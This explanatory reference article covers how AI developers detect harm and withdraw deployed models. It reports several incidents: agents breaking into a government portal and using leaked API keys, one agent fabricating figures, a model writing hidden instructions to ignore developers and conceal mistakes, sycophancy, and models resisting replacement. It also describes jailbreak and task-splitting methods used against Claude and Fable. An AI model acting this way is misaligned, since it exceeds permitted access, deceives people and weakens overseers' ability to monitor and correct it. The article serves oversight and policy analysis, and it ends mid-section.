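# Security of model weights and the ability to withdraw deployed AI systems

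## What withdrawing an AI system means and what it depends on

Withdrawing an AI system means ending some or all users' access to a deployed model. Developers do this for ordinary reasons, such as retiring an old version, but they can also do it as a safety measure if a model turns out to be dangerous after release. Whether that measure works depends on how soon someone notices the danger, who has the power to act, and whether anyone else has a copy of the model. The security of a model's *weights*, the file of numbers that training produces, therefore matters because someone who steals them could keep running the model after its developer withdraws it.

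### Weights, products and copies

A modern language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of different strengths. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths, and a large model has billions or even trillions of them. During training, a program runs huge amounts of text and other data through the network and adjusts the weights slightly when the output misses the target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, says that the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

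Inference happens after training, each time someone uses the model. A computer loads the weights, takes in a prompt and calculates a response. Inference on a large model also needs powerful hardware, but far less than training did. Most of the expense therefore goes into producing a file that can be copied for almost nothing.

Running a copied model requires slightly more than its weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists the other parts needed to run a downloaded model: the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model reads), a full description of the network's architecture, and code to run the model. A thief who stole only the weights would have to find or rebuild these parts, which would take some work, but much less than training a model.

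Most people use AI models only through products built around them. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. If OpenAI took down the ChatGPT app, the weights of GPT-5 would still be on its servers, and the company could offer the model through another interface or keep using it internally. Deleting the app from a phone doesn't affect the model, which was never stored there. Because the weights remain after a withdrawal, a developer can reverse one made by mistake, but the weights can also still be stolen.

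A developer's options for dealing with a dangerous model depend mostly on where the model runs. With a *hosted* model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the user's prompt travels to servers run by the developer or its cloud partners, and only the output comes back. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), this lets the developer check who its customers are, watch for misuse, enforce its rules and repair the model for everyone at once. Some developers also let customers train a hosted model further without giving them the weights. Withdrawal of a hosted model can be partial or complete. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on models in use, counts slowing access, suspending one customer, retiring a version and closing the whole platform as parts of the same off-switch.

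With an *open-weight* model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. The developer can ask Hugging Face or GitHub, where people usually find such files, to take the model down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this deters many casual users. But anyone who already has the weights can keep running them or upload them elsewhere, and they don't have to install a safer version if the developer publishes one.

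### Releasing a model with a way back

One reason to treat withdrawal as a safety measure is that developers' tests before release miss some problems. They miss some of these because people use general-purpose systems in so many ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who got past a model's safety training by rephrasing a harmful request, for instance in the past tense. It also describes an experiment on language models trained to sound warm or empathetic. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be of how a model will behave after release.

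The fallback argument is that tests will miss some dangers whatever anyone does, so a developer should release a system, watch it, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. According to this argument, longer testing isn't enough because some failures appear only among real users. Beyond a certain point, a developer learns less from another month in the laboratory than from a month of careful observation after release. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this approach iterative deployment. The company releases a system, learns from its use, and applies the lessons to the next one, while society gets time to adapt. For dangerous systems, this approach makes sense only if the developer can also withdraw them.

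This argument has some merit, and the approach has worked at least once on a small scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. These were about the easiest conditions possible, since use was limited and entirely internal, unlike a public release with millions of users. Another concern is where the argument puts the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained that the company's account of iterative deployment leans towards release unless someone can prove an immediate danger.

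### The origin of "deployment corrections"

The first full public statement of the fallback argument seems to be *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The American standards agency NIST had already published some advice on deactivating AI systems that misbehave, and other researchers had discussed monitoring after release as one part of evaluating a model. But O'Brien and colleagues found very little public work on what a developer should do once a model already in use turns out to be dangerous, and they set out to describe that process from preparation to the review afterwards.

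They expected problems after release to arise in two ways. First, tests could miss a danger that was already present, because methods for assessing models were immature, some risks exist only when a model meets other systems or determined attackers, some harms take a long time to develop, and a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it ended. Second, a model could become more dangerous after passing its tests. Users connect it to new tools, find better ways of prompting it, or build agents from it (programs that let a model work through a task in many steps on its own), and the developer releases small updates that may not go through the full set of tests. Careful testing helps less with these later changes, because the dangerous combination does not exist when the model is tested.

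Even a small change could lead a company to restrict access to its model, as in one of the paper's invented scenarios. A company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, without altering the model itself. Home-made agents running on the model, which used to stall a few minutes into every hour, now work. Startups build products on them, and a group uses them to destabilise the government of a small country. The company responds by restoring the limit for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers.

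O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers build the capacity to restrict a deployed model quickly, by anything from blocking a single user to shutting the model down completely. They said this requires developers to keep control over access to the model. If a partner firm holds the weights on its own servers, the developer can only ask the partner to withdraw the model, unless a contract obliges the partner to do so. The paper also urged policymakers to look into whether they could require such control for high-risk models.

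The framework describes these restrictions as "largely unenforceable" for open-weight models and does not cover such models. The fallback argument can therefore support releasing a hosted model whose dangers are uncertain, but not publishing its weights, because the developer would give up the control that the argument relies on.

They did not offer withdrawal as a replacement for testing either. They called prevention the best cure and feared that competition would tempt companies to play down risks before release and count on fixing them later. Their paper deals with institutions and procedures. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) took up its term "deployment corrections" in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* and pointed out that the engineering problems remained largely unsolved, including how to shut down a model without breaking the services that depend on it.

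### Two conditions for a withdrawal that works

A withdrawal prevents a given harm only if it comes in time. As a formula:

**detection time + decision time + execution time < time to serious harm**

Detection time runs from the start of the dangerous use or behaviour until a person or program identifies it as dangerous. Decision time runs from then until someone orders the withdrawal or an automatic rule triggers it. Execution time runs from that point until the users in question have lost access, including those who reach the model through a partner's servers. The inequality is this reference's own summary and does not appear in *Deployment corrections*, although its three terms roughly follow the stages of response that the paper describes.

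The deadline for withdrawing a model is the last moment at which doing so would still prevent the harm, and it can come long before anyone gets hurt. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who designs a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. The company may contain the incident if it disables the account early enough, but containment has failed once the user has received the design and shared it widely, even if nobody has fallen ill yet.

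The time available to stop a faulty system varies greatly. In 2012 a software fault at Knight Capital, a trading firm, cost it $440 million in under an hour, and O'Brien and colleagues use the case to argue that some restrictions should trigger automatically. They also mention that Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that had become abusive, after 16 hours, and that Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that generated false information, after three days. Those decisions were quick for a large company, but a response that took as long would have been far too late to prevent Knight Capital's losses.

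Slow harms are not necessarily safe either. If a model gradually damages a labour market, for example, there may never be a single event recognisable as an incident. Detection could then take as long as the harm itself, and the paper leaves open whether withdrawal is the right response to harms of this kind.

The other condition is that no usable copy of the weights exists outside the developer's control. A copy can get out because the developer publishes it, a partner keeps one, or somebody steals it. O'Brien and colleagues add the possibility, hypothetical when they wrote, that a model might copy itself to other machines without permission. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of published ones, possibly with none of the mitigations, though as of December 2025 there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft. Even if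 no weights get out, a competitor can train its own model on the outputs of a hosted one, a technique called distillation, and some of the hosted model's abilities may then survive its withdrawal.

Running a large model for many people takes a lot of computing power, most of which belongs to cloud companies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could help detect and shut down a harmful deployment, even where the developer has no control. That might stop a thief who rents servers, but it would not stop a state with its own data centres.

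To illustrate the two conditions, suppose a company that hosts a model needs 30 hours to notice a certain kind of misuse, 12 hours to decide what to do and 6 hours to cut off access, for a total of 48 hours.

Suppose a criminal group starts using the model to break into a hospital network and needs its help for 20 days, or 480 hours. The company withdraws the model at hour 48, with nine-tenths of that time remaining. The attack fails unless the group can switch to an equally good model.

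Suppose instead that a single user needs only two hours to ask for dangerous instructions, get a complete answer and save it. The same withdrawal would come 46 hours too late. Better monitoring alone would not fix this, because even if the company noticed at once, deciding on the withdrawal and carrying it out would still take 18 hours. Only a safeguard that acts during the session could stop him, such as a classifier, a smaller automated system that blocks harmful requests and outputs. The company still has a reason to withdraw the model, because doing so would prevent later users from getting the same instructions from it.

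In the final case, a member of the criminal group copied the weights and everything needed to run them the day before the attack began, and the group has the hardware. The company again takes 48 hours to notice, decide and cut off access, but the group carries on with its own copy. Responding in 48 seconds would make no difference. The group's copy also runs without the company's filters and logs, so the company can no longer see what the group is doing with it.

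## What monitoring after release detects, and how late

A developer can measure how long a decision and a shutdown take by rehearsing them. Detection time is harder to measure because it starts when the misuse does, before anyone at the company knows about it. Developers of hosted models run a series of checks to shorten it. Anthropic's risk report on its own models lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. Some of these act within seconds and others take weeks, and they need different data.

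### The monitoring chain

Classifiers are the earliest form of monitoring because they run during the conversation. They need only the text of the prompt and the answer, so they work even if the developer stores nothing. Their main weakness is that they cover only a small part of a user's activity, so someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces may get every piece past them.

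Agents need a different kind of check because they can do damage through actions as well as words. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a documentation page for programmers, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system can stop a conversation, but it works asynchronously, so the agent may act before the review is finished. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and it tells programmers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* says models may learn to omit, shape or hide their visible reasoning, which might leave monitors like this with less to review.

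Later analysis searches stored records for patterns across many conversations or accounts. OpenAI describes one such method on its alignment blog. AI judges search old ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, check whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain it, and group the results by theme. The judges use mood only to choose which conversations to inspect. The method covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

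Human investigators take over when a pattern looks serious. Anthropic used automated safeguards and investigations by its Threat Intelligence team to find the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Investigators need more than the text of conversations, because they also have to work out which accounts belong to the same group, who is behind them and what happened to the targets.

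Outsiders can find problems the developer missed. A bug bounty pays them to look for ways around a model's safeguards, which reveals weaknesses but doesn't show whether anyone has already exploited them. Victims can report an attack, but only if they notice it and know whom to tell. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company detected the intrusion itself and announced it without knowing which model was responsible, Scientific American reported.

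The last step in the chain is notifying victims and authorities. Fortune (2026) noted that the European Union legally requires this for some serious incidents. Notification lets other people protect themselves, though it doesn't help the developer detect anything. To protect themselves, they need technical evidence they can verify, and the message has to reach someone who will read it.

### Where the data is missing

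Some business customers have agreements that the developer won't keep their prompts and outputs. A classifier can still act on their traffic, but nobody can search it later for patterns. If a partner's cloud runs the model, the records may stay with the partner, and the developer sees only what the two companies have agreed to share. The developer sees none of the traffic when others run the model from published or stolen weights.

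Even a company's complete records cover only its own models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) acknowledges that the company can see only how people use Claude. A group that split its work among Claude, a rival's model and a downloaded one would look less active to each developer than it was.

Stolen credentials cause a different problem because the misuse appears under an honest customer's name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic may have taken more or less time than that to notice them.

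### Misuse that Anthropic caught

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

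To get Claude to help, the operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. Their software also broke each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that each looked legitimate on their own. The group was eventually detected because it sustained the attack. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, and it put far more data into Claude than it got back as text, because Claude was sorting through stolen files. An analyst can see these patterns in an account's traffic over time, but not in a single request.

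Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. This was quick for an investigation of that size but slow compared with the attacks. In Anthropic's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to get from scanning a target to exploring its internal systems, and two to six hours to log in to a database, copy its contents and sort them. The human operators' reviews of this work took minutes. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams, and banning Claude accounts would not lock those teams out.

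Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took, but it concedes that the group stayed hidden long enough to launch its attacks. Monitoring was also not the only reason few break-ins succeeded. Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic published its next large set of cases on 10 September 2026, covering operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found that by then every type of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, had adopted GTG-1002's way of working. In one case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for large data thefts, went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

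The same publication includes five case studies about biology. *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that people had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The users got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research, according to McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Some of the work may have been gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

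"Could support" is a much weaker claim than "was building a weapon." Much of this research also has peaceful uses, and a scientist in a blocked country might hide his location just to use Claude. Still, these users got past Anthropic's controls for a time, and a ban can't take back answers they had already received.

Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models in this period, apart from one case of illicit distillation. The extra safeguards on those models may be working, but attackers may also have preferred models that were easier to get, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

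### Learning from real use

These cases give some support to OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment. OpenAI argues that the best time to act on a risk is when its first harmful effects appear, before it fully materialises, and it continues to evaluate models after deploying them. The espionage campaign is a fair example of how a company can learn this way. Evaluations had already shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, but Anthropic wrote that the speed with which attackers had used such capabilities at scale stood out. Afterwards the company improved its cyber classifiers and started building a system to detect autonomous attacks early. Laboratory testers might well have thought of the cover story about security work, but they would have had more trouble predicting how a well-funded group would combine it with custom software and use both against 30 targets.

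But this lesson came from harm to the organisations that GTG-1002 broke into. Monitoring can raise an alert only once there is something to detect, so some harm can happen before the first alert. That may be acceptable for frequent and fairly small harms, such as scams, since a developer can learn from the first hundred cases how to stop the next ten thousand. The argument for iterative deployment is therefore strongest where a single failure is survivable, and weak for rare and very large harms, because the first case could be the disaster.

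Developers can reduce the harm done before monitoring detects a failure by keeping early use inside the company. OpenAI did this with the model for long-running tasks, which had failures that the company's evaluations missed. But an internal model with internet access can harm outsiders. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's internal models broke into an Australian government website.

### The Medicare portal case

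This case arose from OpenAI's own use of a model, not from customer misuse. OpenAI was running an experimental model in training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products, and did not intend to release it, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Having fewer safeguards makes such a model more likely to do something harmful. But detection ought to be easier than with customer misuse, because the developer runs the model itself and doesn't have to deal with customers' privacy settings or a partner's servers.

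OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), it turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

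The agent found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the portal's public interface, without an account or password. It ran commands, copied internal files and non-public aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

OpenAI didn't notice the breach for 54 days. It found it on 11 August, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), and its security team had documented it by the next day. No alarm had gone off, and OpenAI found this case, among others, while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs. It had started that review after the Hugging Face breach in July to see whether its agents had affected anyone else.

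OpenAI took another 30 days to tell the Australian government. Early on 10 September, Australian time, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message on the afternoon of 11 September. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the agency told the Australian Cyber Security Centre five days after the email, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reported. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September.

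Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That isn't a very good defence, because the month of waiting did not produce an accurate account. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its later public statement listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. Kwon himself said it would have been better to tell people early, with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

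OpenAI's review found activity affecting three other Australian government bodies, though not all of it was a break-in. In one case, an agent used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system. In another, agents downloaded material from the Institute of Health and Welfare that seems to have been public.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and that an alarm goes off if a model interacts with the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this let the company warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. It is unclear whether the 48 hours ran from the intrusion or from its discovery, but if they ran from the intrusion, this was a large improvement on 84 days.

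Searching old records is slower and more expensive. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reported that OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic did a similar search after the Hugging Face breach. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no comparable case on Australian government sites.

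### How long detection took

On 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on its models' behaviour. None of them concerned Medicare. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives dates precise enough to calculate a delay for two of them. On 15 May, an internal model that was looking for revenue figures tried API keys that strangers had left exposed on GitHub. One key worked but didn't give it the figures, so it made them up. OpenAI discovered this ten days later. On 18 July, an unreleased model of the Astra family wrote instructions resembling jailbreaks into its own working summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found these after 22 days.

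The table lists these cases alongside the ones above. The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and press coverage of it.

| Case | Type | Date of event | Developer knew | Disclosed | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | Customer misuse | Start not published | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | Anthropic |
| Biological research with Claude | Customer misuse | Disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 | By August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Anthropic |
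| Exposed API keys | Developer's own agent | 15 May 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | Developer's own agent | 18 June 2026 | 11 August 2026 | To the government 10 September 2026, to the public later that month | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | Developer's own agents | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July 2026, by Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Instructions in summaries | Developer's own agent | 18 July 2026 | 9 August 2026 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |

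In the four cases with exact dates, the developer took between one and eight weeks to discover the incident. All four involve OpenAI's own agents, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a company notices a customer who is trying to hide. The public usually found out later than the developer. OpenAI published the API key case four months after it happened, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* mentions an unauthorised file upload from October 2025 that became public only in September 2026.

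OpenAI has conceded that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in The Tribune, *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*). It now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). Complex cases, including those that affect outsiders, have no fixed timetable, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. A case like Medicare would therefore still have no publication deadline, though Kwon has promised that the company will tell victims immediately.

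### Why there is no detection rate

Nobody knows what share of dangerous incidents monitoring catches, because nobody knows how many happen. The table lists six that developers or victims caught, and it would look the same whether those were all the incidents that occurred or one percent of 600.

On 1 August 2026 the Medicare breach was six weeks old, but no table of cases could have included it because neither OpenAI nor Services Australia knew about it. The average delay in known cases is probably too short for the same reason, since it leaves out breaches that nobody has found yet, even those that happened a year ago.

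The choice of which cases to publish distorts the evidence further. Developers supplied most of these cases, so it isn't surprising that they usually noticed first. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which aren't typical misuse. OpenAI likewise warned that its reports describe individual instances and aren't evidence of how often models misbehave, according to Varghese in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. Anthropic's count of 832 banned accounts is also hard to interpret, because if it doubled next year, that could mean twice as much misuse or better detection of the same amount.

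OpenAI does give percentages for one kind of behaviour. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, its monitor found instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15 percent of the summaries it checked, compared with 0.27 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The fall is encouraging if the monitor was equally good at reading both models, but the figure would also have fallen if Astra had become better at hiding such instructions.

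A developer can measure a detection rate by having testers stage, say, a hundred attacks without warning the staff who monitor the system, then counting how many the staff catch. The rate would be valid for similar attacks but might be far too high for a new method. Searching old records can turn up misuse that nobody thought to stage, but it finds it late. If OpenAI's review uncovered a breach from November 2025 a year after it happened, that delay would be the longest in the table.

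## Deciding on a withdrawal and carrying it out

A developer that learns its model is doing harm has to decide what to switch off and for whom. A complete shutdown is the surest option as long as nobody else has the weights, but it takes the model away from every honest user. A developer with no other option may hesitate to shut the model down, so developers need narrower measures too.

### From blocking a user to deleting the weights

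O'Brien and colleagues sorted the options into limits on who can use a model, how often and for what purposes, and on what the model can do, with shutdown as the most drastic option. The table lists seven measures, roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking users | Accounts the developer has identified | Everyone else's access, including new accounts that the same people open |
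| Rate limits | Misuse that needs many requests in a short time | Misuse that needs only a few answers |
| Stricter classifiers | Requests and outputs that the classifier recognises | The model's underlying abilities, which a new jailbreak may reach |
| Removing tools | Actions such as browsing the web or running code | Written answers, which a user can act on himself |
| Rolling back to an earlier version | Faults that the latest update introduced | Faults that the earlier version shares |
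| Full suspension | All customers' access | The weights on the developer's servers, and any copies elsewhere |
| Deleting the weights | Any further use or theft of the deleted copies | Copies elsewhere, and other models trained on the deleted model's outputs |

These measures are ordered roughly by how much honest users lose. The best measure depends on how the harm happens. A rate limit would have slowed the espionage group GTG-1002, which sent Claude several requests per second, but it would not stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer. Cutting off internet access would have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal, but blocking users would not have, because OpenAI was running the agent itself.

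Developers can also combine measures, for example by suspending a model for everyone except an allowlist of users approved in advance, such as hospitals or outside auditors. This can still be risky. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, the weights of a rival's model leak, and people use that model to write attacks that get past another company's filters. The company considers keeping its allowlist but decides to shut off everyone, because the attackers could use the leaked model to break into the approved accounts.

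Stricter classifiers are attractive because they work outside the model, so a developer can replace one without retraining the model. But the model can still do whatever the classifier blocks. Training the model to refuse has a similar weakness. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it steers the model away from dangerous outputs without removing the ability to produce them.

A rollback helps only if the older version doesn't have the same problem. In another of their scenarios, a model secretly takes computing power from other copies of itself to finish a task. The company shuts it down and won't restore any earlier model until it has tested that model for the same tendency. Testing first is right, but it leaves customers without a model to use in the meantime.

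### Why a retired model still exists

A developer that retires a model can keep its weights, and storing them costs very little.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was that some Claude models had behaved badly in safety tests when they faced replacement, and Anthropic thought a less final kind of retirement might make such behavior less likely. It also wanted to keep old models available for research, and it mentioned users who value particular models and the possibility that models have welfare.

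Under this promise, Anthropic has a growing archive to guard. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the last row of the table. O'Brien and colleagues include deletion and even physical destruction among their measures, and a developer might want both for a model that nobody should ever run again. Deletion would only work if it covered every backup and every partner's copy.

### The GPT-4o rollback

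In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, released on 25 April, had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good.

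Users noticed almost immediately and posted examples online. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. The next day it began returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

This was a relatively easy decision. OpenAI chose the correction itself, the evidence was public and hardly anyone disputed it, and users still had a working model they had been using a few days earlier. None of this was true of the best-documented emergency suspension so far, in which Anthropic withdrew two models under a government order it thought was wrong.

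### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable to the general public, with classifiers that blocked a wide range of cybersecurity requests. It gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. According to Anthropic, Mythos could find and exploit such flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

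Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials that was supposed to be about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

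The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. Eastern call in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He based it on export controls, a legal basis that lawyers have questioned. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable or Mythos. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

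The order left Americans free to use both models, but it covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed online.

The best record of the timing is a log that one user, Willison (2026), published in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, a blog post named after Anthropic's announcement. His script sent Fable the word "hi" about once a minute. It got an answer at 9:57 p.m. Eastern and its first error at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The error message included an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Claude model.

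Restoring the models took much longer. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for a limited group. The group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services from 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer. Most users had been without Fable for about 18 days.

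### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic argued from the start that the Amazon researchers had found nothing special. It reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Kimi K2.7 is open-weight, so no government could withdraw it, and anyone who wanted this kind of help could get it from that model.

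Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but some outsiders supported it. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending software should be able to ask. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also called the jailbreak minor at most, though Techzine acknowledged that it knew few of the specifics.

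This is a good argument about the vulnerabilities in the report, but it is less conclusive about Fable itself. An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set. From that point of view, it matters little that a weaker model could find the same flaws. The worry is that people who can get past Fable's safeguards for a simple task might, with more effort, do so for a task that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed no such abilities, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. That makes the worry less pressing, but testers may have missed such a jailbreak.

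Because Lutnick gave no reason, most of what is known about the government's thinking comes from officials' remarks, many of them anonymous. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A senior official also blamed the company's response (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). White House officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation (Fortune, 2026).

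There may have been other reasons. A source told Albergotti that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved to use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

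If these reports are accurate, the jailbreak was only part of the reason for the order, and testing by Anthropic could not have settled the matter that Friday. The remedy for the jailbreak was also much milder than the suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also causes harmless requests to be refused more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

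### How fast and how selective the cut was

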